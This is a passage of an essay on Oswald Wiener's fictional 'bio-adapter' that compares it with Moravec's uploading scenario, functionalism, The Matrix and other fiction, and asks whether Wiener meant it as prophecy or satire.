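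Moravec accepts the duplicate as the same person. If a machine makes two copies of a traveller, both are the traveller, just as a sentence printed in many books is still one sentence. They become different people only as their lives diverge. Destroying one immediately would kill nobody, but destroying one after a year would be murder. On this theory an instant scan preserves a person as well as slow surgery does, so the gradual method mainly reassures the patient. Wiener has no such theory in the appendix, so he has to rely entirely on the slowness of the process to preserve the person.

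A stronger reply comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. Someone who thinks that experience fades during the operation must imagine a patient who describes, remembers and believes a red apple to be vivid, but barely experiences the colour any more. Nothing in the patient's thinking has malfunctioned, yet they are completely wrong about their own experience. Functionalists find this harder to believe than the idea that electronics can support experience. They can also point out that living bodies constantly exchange their matter, so staying the same person cannot depend on keeping the same atoms.

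The functionalist reply is fairly persuasive about consciousness but less so about identity, because a duplicate would perform all the same functions and still be a second individual. An essay in The New Atlantis likens uploaders' hopes to the idea of a voodoo priest imprisoning a soul in a doll. Moravec starts from matter alone but admits that pattern identity has "clear dualistic implications", since a mind that can move between machines has an existence apart from any of them. Wiener's word "carriers" has the same implication.

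Even a convinced functionalist should hesitate to say that the bio-adapter's occupant survives. The functionalist argument for survival applies when new parts do what the old ones did, but Wiener's adapter produces its occupant's wishes from the first stage and adds circuits and senses in the second. It also controls the occupant's mental states in every detail, so it could produce a feeling of continuity whether or not anything had continued. Moravec's patient can at least check the process with a screen and a button, and the drastic changes to the mind come only after the transfer.

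### The brain in the Mediamatic review

The Mediamatic reviewer avoided these difficulties by ending the account of the bio-adapter while the occupant still has a brain. The review presents Wiener's 1990 book on artificial intelligence as the sequel, in which Wiener asks whether machines could take over the brain's work too.

Wiener had already gone further in 1969 than this progression suggests. The mistake is understandable, because when he has blocks of "solid logic" replace cellular circuits, he mentions only the peripheral nervous system, the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. But he then gives consciousness new carriers, which implies that the brain is replaced too, since consciousness would otherwise keep the carrier it had. Schröter also takes the passage to mean that more advanced components replace the brain step by step.

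The reviewer's description is closer to Moravec's brain in a vat, before the grey matter fails. The label "thought experiment" could apply equally well to a machine that replaced the brain. Moravec was happy for readers to treat his own proposals as thought experiments, though he considered them "real, highly desirable, possibilities for the foreseeable future".

### The Matrix

In the Wachowskis' *The Matrix* (1999), the hacker Neo learns that he has spent his life in a simulation. According to SF Encyclopedia's entry *Matrix, The*, everyone shares this simulated version of 1999, but the real date is some two centuries later, and a global machine intelligence confines and farms the human race.

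Schröter links The Matrix to Wiener's second stage in a footnote, and in his main text he connects it with Lem's apparatus for a whole planet. Lem's apparatus is the better match, since the Wachowskis also put a population into one simulation and have machines keep the bodies alive. Neo can escape because he still has a body to wake up in. Wiener's occupant could conceivably be rescued during the first stage, but no one would be left to rescue after the second.

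Two scenes in The Matrix are closer to Wiener than its general plot is, although Schröter's footnote mentions neither. In one, a rebel called Cypher, tired of the miserable real world, offers to betray his friends if the machines will return him to the simulation with no memory. Cypher asks for this ignorance, whereas Wiener's occupant is tricked into it by the false exit. In a later scene, an agent of the machines explains that the first Matrix was a perfect world and that people would not accept it. Wiener had allowed for this problem by having his adapter always hold a little back to keep its occupant in suspense.

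The machines in the film exploit their prisoners, as the pollsters do in Galouye's novel, so a viewer can side with the rebels without asking whether a pleasant illusion is bad in itself.

### Did any of them know Wiener's text?

There is no known evidence that Moravec, Kurzweil or the Wachowskis had read Wiener. His book came out long before their work, so they could have read it, but the appendix first appeared in English in 2001, after *Mind Children* and *The Matrix*, though four years before *The Singularity Is Near*. Wiener mentioned Kurzweil to Dany in 2014, 45 years after the book came out.

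Moravec has Austrian roots, as Seyringer notes, and the catalogue of the Ars Electronica festival in Linz includes Moravec's essay *The Universal Robot*. Somebody there might have told him about the bio-adapter, but this possible contact is not evidence of what he read.

There is better evidence for the novelist Vernor Vinge as a source. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec credits him with a "particularly slow and gentle" transfer in *True Names*. In the story, an old woman who is becoming senile writes computer routines to replace her mental abilities as she loses them, and hopes to finish before she dies. The adapter does the same to its occupant, who knows nothing about it, whereas she does it to herself deliberately and among other people on a network.

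The wider idea of keeping minds in computers is also older than Wiener's book. Arthur C. Clarke used it in his 1956 novel *The City and the Stars*. Several commentators count the novel among the first stories about mind uploading, according to *Cyborg Mind*, a book on the ethics of connecting brains to computers. Clarke's city stores its inhabitants as patterns of information in a Central Computer and sends them out again in cloned bodies, in cycles of about a thousand years.

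## Did Wiener mean it as a prophecy, a proposal or a satire?

Wiener probably meant the bio-adapter as a satire built around a problem he took seriously, though he never said so explicitly. Schröter left the question open, and the curators in Graz called the bio-adapter "partly ironic". Wiener gave his own explanation in the 2014 interview, nearly half a century after the first draft.

### The prospectus

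Read literally, the appendix is a sales pitch for a complete solution to all the world's problems. There is support for this reading elsewhere in the book, where Wiener writes that anarchy is not enough and that only anomie, the absence of all norms, could satisfy. Mikuláš reports that Horst Kurz, who wrote a 1992 dissertation on the bio-adapter, thought it only a step from Wiener's solipsism to an anarchism of the individual. Somebody who wants to escape every rule made by other people, including language, might well want a machine with nobody else in it.

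The style makes this hard to believe. In the foreword Wiener praises scientific prose for its brevity, logical construction, wealth of facts and apparent consistency, and adds that one would almost like to believe it. Then he calls it "rotwelsch", German for thieves' cant. He wrote the appendix in this style. Mikuláš, who quotes the passage, also hears cynicism in the quotation marks Wiener puts around plain words such as "things", "the outside" and "objective knowledge". Mikuláš sees the suit as a torture chamber whose occupant receives cruelties as lovely presents, and finally as a coffin.

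Wiener undermines his scholarly manner in the rest of the book too. As the complete review notes, he puts the index at the front, breaks off on page fifty to criticise the first forty-nine pages, calls the book boring and stupid, and lists eight Doctor Dolittle novels in the bibliography. Hans Wolfschütz called the result a "self-ironizing treatise". But at least one reader took the book seriously. Cipani prints a letter in which the reader told Rowohlt that, according to appendix C, passages essential for understanding the book were missing, and asked how to get them.

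Stanitzek traces the same play back to the title. Many entries in the foreword consist of a heading, a comma and a remark. In one, the heading "psychology" is followed by the remark that whoever reads this is stupid. The title has the same form, so on this reading Wiener announces the improvement of central Europe and then remarks that it is a novel.

Wiener may also have been mocking himself. According to Höllwerth's summary of the afterword by Thomas Eder, who edited the 2013 edition, Wiener's ideal was to end the book with a formula of two or three pages that would settle every question about thinking and understanding, completely and without contradiction. He could not produce one. Instead, near the end of the book, he takes a few pages to describe a machine that solves all the world's problems. The two promises are so alike that the second looks like a parody of the first.

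Wiener's remark that the adapter has taken the place of the state can be read literally, as good news that the occupant is rid of the state, or satirically, as meaning that the adapter finishes the state's job. His other remarks favour the satirical reading. He writes that democracy bases the state on language, and that precisely this makes it total and therefore totalitarian. (Höllwerth objects that Wiener ignores the difference between a democracy and the Nazi state, which also used language for its purposes.) Someone who thought this about democracy is unlikely to have seen freedom in a machine that uses language to instil beliefs in its occupant. The false exit also suggests that Wiener had a low opinion of what rebels really want, since honours and a generous income are enough to satisfy the person who insisted on leaving.

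The best evidence for prophecy is a sentence in the notes where Wiener writes that cybernetics offers the first solution to the problems history has raised, namely a hope of freeing people from their struggle with the environment. He writes that computers will soon be able to take over part of this struggle, and in fact already have, and that cybernetics will eventually take charge of all research and knowledge. Mikuláš considers the vision largely fulfilled, and with frightening accuracy. But in the German, as Mikuláš quotes it, the verb of the last clause is in the subjunctive that German writers use to report a claim without vouching for it. The grammar does not settle the matter, because the earlier claims about cybernetics and computers are in the indicative. On the same page, however, Wiener cites Schopenhauer's remark that understanding stops where calculation begins. Wiener was more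 likely repeating the promises of cybernetics than making one of his own. He also did not think much of looking ahead, since he says in the foreword that it is getting to be time to abolish the future.

### What Wiener said in 2014

Dany's interview appeared in *Spike*'s winter 2014 issue, when Wiener was 79. Wiener traced the machine to two ideas, one about society and one about knowledge.

He had thought of society as a homeostat, and had noticed that cybernetics worked to prevent anything new. His example was the Copernican revolution. Ptolemaic astronomers put the earth at the centre and accounted for the planets' paths with epicycles, small circles riding on larger ones. In Wiener's telling, they gave up the system mainly because the epicycles multiplied and the calculations became too complicated, and with modern computers they could have kept it for perhaps another hundred years. A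 computer can thus prolong an old way of seeing the world just when its contradictions are about to force people into a new one. The adapter does this for a single person by removing every discomfort that might have driven them to change their life.

The idea about knowledge starts from the fact that people have only representations of reality. Evolution has fitted people to the small part of the physical world that matters for staying alive, the part their organs react to and they can act on. Wiener said this relation to reality "is already a bioadaptor". On this view everybody is born in a bio-adapter, so nobody would need to climb into the machine. Kurz had read the appendix similarly in 1992, as a metaphor for a present in which an adapter already surrounds us. The literary scholar Massimo Salgaro thought the appendix might describe capitalism.

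These two explanations are hard to reconcile. If the adapter stands for a society that suppresses novelty, Wiener is attacking something people could change. But if it stands for perception itself, there is nothing to attack, and his "desertion" from all world-pictures looks impossible, because the deserter would keep the same sense organs. The only way out would be the second stage, when the adapter tries out senses that no human body has. This may be why Wiener never dismissed his machine altogether.

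Wiener dismissed the part of the bio-adapter for which Dany gave him the most credit, the idea of a machine that is itself intelligent and invents new needs. He said it was one of several digressions and "pure fantasy", since no such devices existed yet, but he did not call them impossible.

The only thing Wiener said he made fun of in the 1969 book was a kind of "cybernetic" glue, a fiction that nevertheless works. He complained that physicists use the same glue when they calculate on several incompatible levels and then join them by creative accounting, which has made weather forecasts much better though nobody can explain why. The description fits the false exit rather well, since the adapter joins remembered faces to invented ones there and the illusion depends on the occupant not seeing the join.

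Wiener attributed the idea that machines are about to take over everything to "popular philosophers" such as Vinge and Kurzweil, and he shared Dany's doubts about it. He was still somewhat uneasy, and said that perhaps consciousness and meaning were necessary only for a particular era in the evolution of the universe, and that neither would exist afterwards. This is bleaker than the appendix, in which only consciousness survives.

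He also defended the adapter a little, arguing that it could be seen not only as a self-regulating narcissist but also as an "experimental workshop", and that billions of adapters would not necessarily bring evolution to a standstill. This is hard to reconcile with the homeostat. Billions of machines, each trying out new circuits and sensations, might produce a lot of variety, but discoveries would be hard to share between sealed adapters.

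### The dandy

The workshop came up while Wiener was comparing the adapter with the dandy. By a dandy he meant a metaphysician who suffers from the thought that he can be explained. The dandy experiments on himself mercilessly to find out how he works, hoping to become more fluid and extend his powers, and he keeps the results from everyone else. He treats other people as sets of rules, as machines, so that he can predict and steer them, mostly by talking. Wiener's example was Oscar Wilde, who could fascinate a group of clever Londoners every evening just by the way he spoke.

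The adapter behaves like a dandy towards its occupant. It works out the rules of the person's behaviour, reveals nothing about itself and changes the person's beliefs by speaking. The occupant is much less like a dandy. A dandy also applies the method to himself, which Wiener called a small but crucial difference, and may discover things he dislikes. In the adapter, the machine makes the discoveries about the occupant, who learns only that they have become cleverer and better looking.

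*Spike*'s introduction presents the dandy as someone who preserves his difference from machines by observing himself. Jakob Schillinger, in the abstract of an article on Wiener's dandyism, thinks the issue is less the difference between human and machine than how components such as people and computers come to form one machine through recursive communication, in which each side's output becomes the other's input. This account fits the bio-adapter, whose occupant becomes a component by communicating with it, well before it replaces any nerves with circuits.

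### How far to trust the interview

Schillinger dates Wiener's writings on dandyism to the late 1970s and early 1980s, a decade after the novel. The comparison therefore probably shows how Wiener later understood the machine more than what he intended when he designed it. His interest in controlling people with words is certainly older, since it appears throughout the 1969 book.

Wiener's other answers need similar care. Dany brought up the homeostat and Ashby's name, and Wiener adopted the word at the start of his reply. Wiener also said that he was no longer the person who had written the book and no longer hated as he used to. Cipani, who consulted him while translating the novel into Italian, also had the impression that Wiener considered himself "another" than its author and preferred to discuss newer problems. Wiener did not dispute Cipani's interpretations or claim to know the correct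 one, because he thought the work allowed many.

Some of what Wiener told Dany can nevertheless be checked against the book. In the notes, he complains that solutions devised within a "higher context" almost systematically prevent solutions of other kinds. This is an earlier form of his argument about Copernicus, so he did not make that argument up for Dany. His argument about evolution has less support. In the passages that Mikuláš quotes from 1969, language prescribes "narrow lanes" to consciousness, and people border on communication instead of on the world. By 2014 Wiener seems to have given evolution the role he had earlier given language. His claim of "pure fantasy" is somewhat believable because Dany was offering him credit for a remarkable prediction and he turned part of it down.

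### A distorting mirror

Eder and Cipani discussed the novel in Graz in June 2026, during the exhibition. The announcement, Halle für Kunst's *On « die verbesserung von mitteleuropa, novel » by Oswald Wiener*, describes the book as an essay that subverts and parodies itself. The book's target is behaviourism, understood as a mindset that shapes science and politics and conditions people until they lose their individuality. The announcement calls the bio-adapter a "distorting mirror" of this development. On this reading, Wiener was giving an exaggerated description of the society he lived in.

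The announcement adds that Wiener thought the system had already absorbed criticism and resistance. This may explain why he wrote a brochure. If he was a satirist who expected the system to absorb his protest too, he had good reason to present the system's offer himself and make it more generous than anyone else would.

The mirror is a very convincing account of the first stage, in which the adapter monitors a person's reactions and supplies inputs to produce particular ones. It fits the second stage less well, because the adapter carefully preserves consciousness, including the felt quality of each sensation, and a strict behaviourist has no use for consciousness. Wiener's comments to Dany suggest why he kept it. He said that while writing the book he rejected one authority after another until "effectively there was nothing there any more, only consciousness", and that a metaphysics of consciousness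 was the only thing he did not reject. The adapter likewise removes the world, the body and the nerves and leaves only consciousness, so that part of the appendix does not read like ridicule.

Höllwerth is less inclined to treat the book's aggression as a game. He deliberately reads its violence as though some of it were real, and asks whether the novel ends in an anti-humanist rampage or still seeks a dialogue with its readers. He has grounds for asking, since Wiener recalled in an essay that the Vienna Group had dreamed of using machine guns and hand grenades in a performance. Martin Kubaczek, who wrote a monograph on the novel, also found no playful lightness in it and called its anger deadly serious. For Höllwerth, the bio-adapter is the novel's final act of violence, because Wiener has the machine extinguish the being who suffered from the oppositions between mind and matter and between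 language and reality, rather than reconcile them. Höllwerth argues that because meaning exists only for people and between people, a posthuman cosmos would have none, and even Wiener's novel would become meaningless.

Höllwerth concludes that the novel engages its readers in dialogue. He argues that a work of art, unlike real terror, moves people by addressing them and leaves them free to resist and criticise it. He even thinks the book suggests, by showing the opposite, a utopia in which language connects people. This is weak evidence of Wiener's intentions, since the argument would apply to almost any book. But it does point to a real difference between the novel and the machine, because a reader whom Wiener insults can shut the book, while an occupant who asks to leave the adapter only gets more of it.

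Wiener would probably have rejected the premise about meaning. He told Dany that a spoken word is a sequence of vibrations in the air and conveys no content, because listeners produce the content in their own minds. If so, a solitary consciousness could still have meanings without anyone to share them.

Mikuláš is more interested in how Wiener mixes literature with science. He agrees with Kurz that the book tries to unite the two and also denounces both. A purely literary reading misses the argument with behaviourism. Rolf Herken, who edited Wiener's writings on the theory of knowledge in 1996, complained that literary scholars valued Wiener more than they understood him. Herken included the notes on the bio-adapter in that volume, although he mentions that Wiener regarded them as poetry. The two views may be compatible, since Wiener said in 2008 that poetry and art were for him a kind of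 forerunner of scientific thinking. The adapter could therefore be both a parody and a first attempt at a theory.

### What the later theory allows

Wiener spent decades on his theory of thinking, which he based on self-observations. Röller quotes one of them. Wiener was lying awake at night, wondering what would become of his books, when he gradually noticed that he was cutting something. He felt the pressure of his hand on the instrument, could not tell which hand it was, and found that the thought of the books had gone. He wanted his theory to account for such transitions.

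By 1990, in the Mediamatic reviewer's words, Wiener saw "no fundamental obstacle" to reproducing human thought processes in other hardware. This fits the other views that the review describes. Wiener regarded "consciousness" and "ego" as shorthand for mechanical processes. He was not troubled by the halting problem, the proof that no general procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever stop, because human intelligence faces the same limit.

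In 2014, however, he told Dany that machines cannot understand. A person who understands harmonic vibration can write down a formula and derive everything else from it. A computer, he said, needs no formula, only speed, memory and a vast number of trials. It does on one level, that of the sign, what a human being does on several. According to Halle für Kunst, he called the result "dummy intelligence".

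These positions are consistent, because in 1990 Wiener was describing what a machine could be, and in 2014 he was describing the machines that existed. His account of symbols connects the two. He pictured consciousness as a screen, with an apparatus behind it that produces what appears there. A symbol on the screen gives the thinker access to a structure that he can unfold when necessary. The programs Wiener knew had only "flat" symbols with nothing behind them, and their apparent intelligence was really in the programmer's head. A machine that also had the structures would differ from these programs. He wrote that if someone showed him one that visibly worked by the processes he found in himself, he would simply learn to live with the view that it thought as he did.

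In Mikuláš's account, Wiener is stricter and holds that algorithms cannot in principle produce higher intelligence. But in the 1990 sentence Mikuláš quotes, Wiener objects more narrowly to the determinism of a closed system, and he grants that the organism is completely determined too. At the end of his life, Wiener was more cautious than the Mediamatic reviewer suggests. Schwarz, Raab and Eder (2023), in *Oswald Wiener's Theory of Thought*, quote him as wanting to contrast introspection with automata theory, the mathematics of abstract machines, rather than merge them. He asked which of the relationships he found in his own thinking could pass for relationships within a formal system, and did not assume that all of them would.

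None of this makes Wiener an advocate of uploading, since building a machine that thinks is different from moving a particular person into one. But his theory does provide a test that the appendix lacks, which is whether a replacement keeps the structures behind the symbols. In the first stage the adapter represents its occupant only from outside, as a map of branchings, and a mind built from such a map would be what Wiener later called flat. Moravec's robot surgeon partly meets this test, because each simulated layer has to send the right signals to the rest of the brain. Within a layer, however, the patient's screen compares only signals, and Wiener had accused the behaviourists of seeing only signals in an organism.
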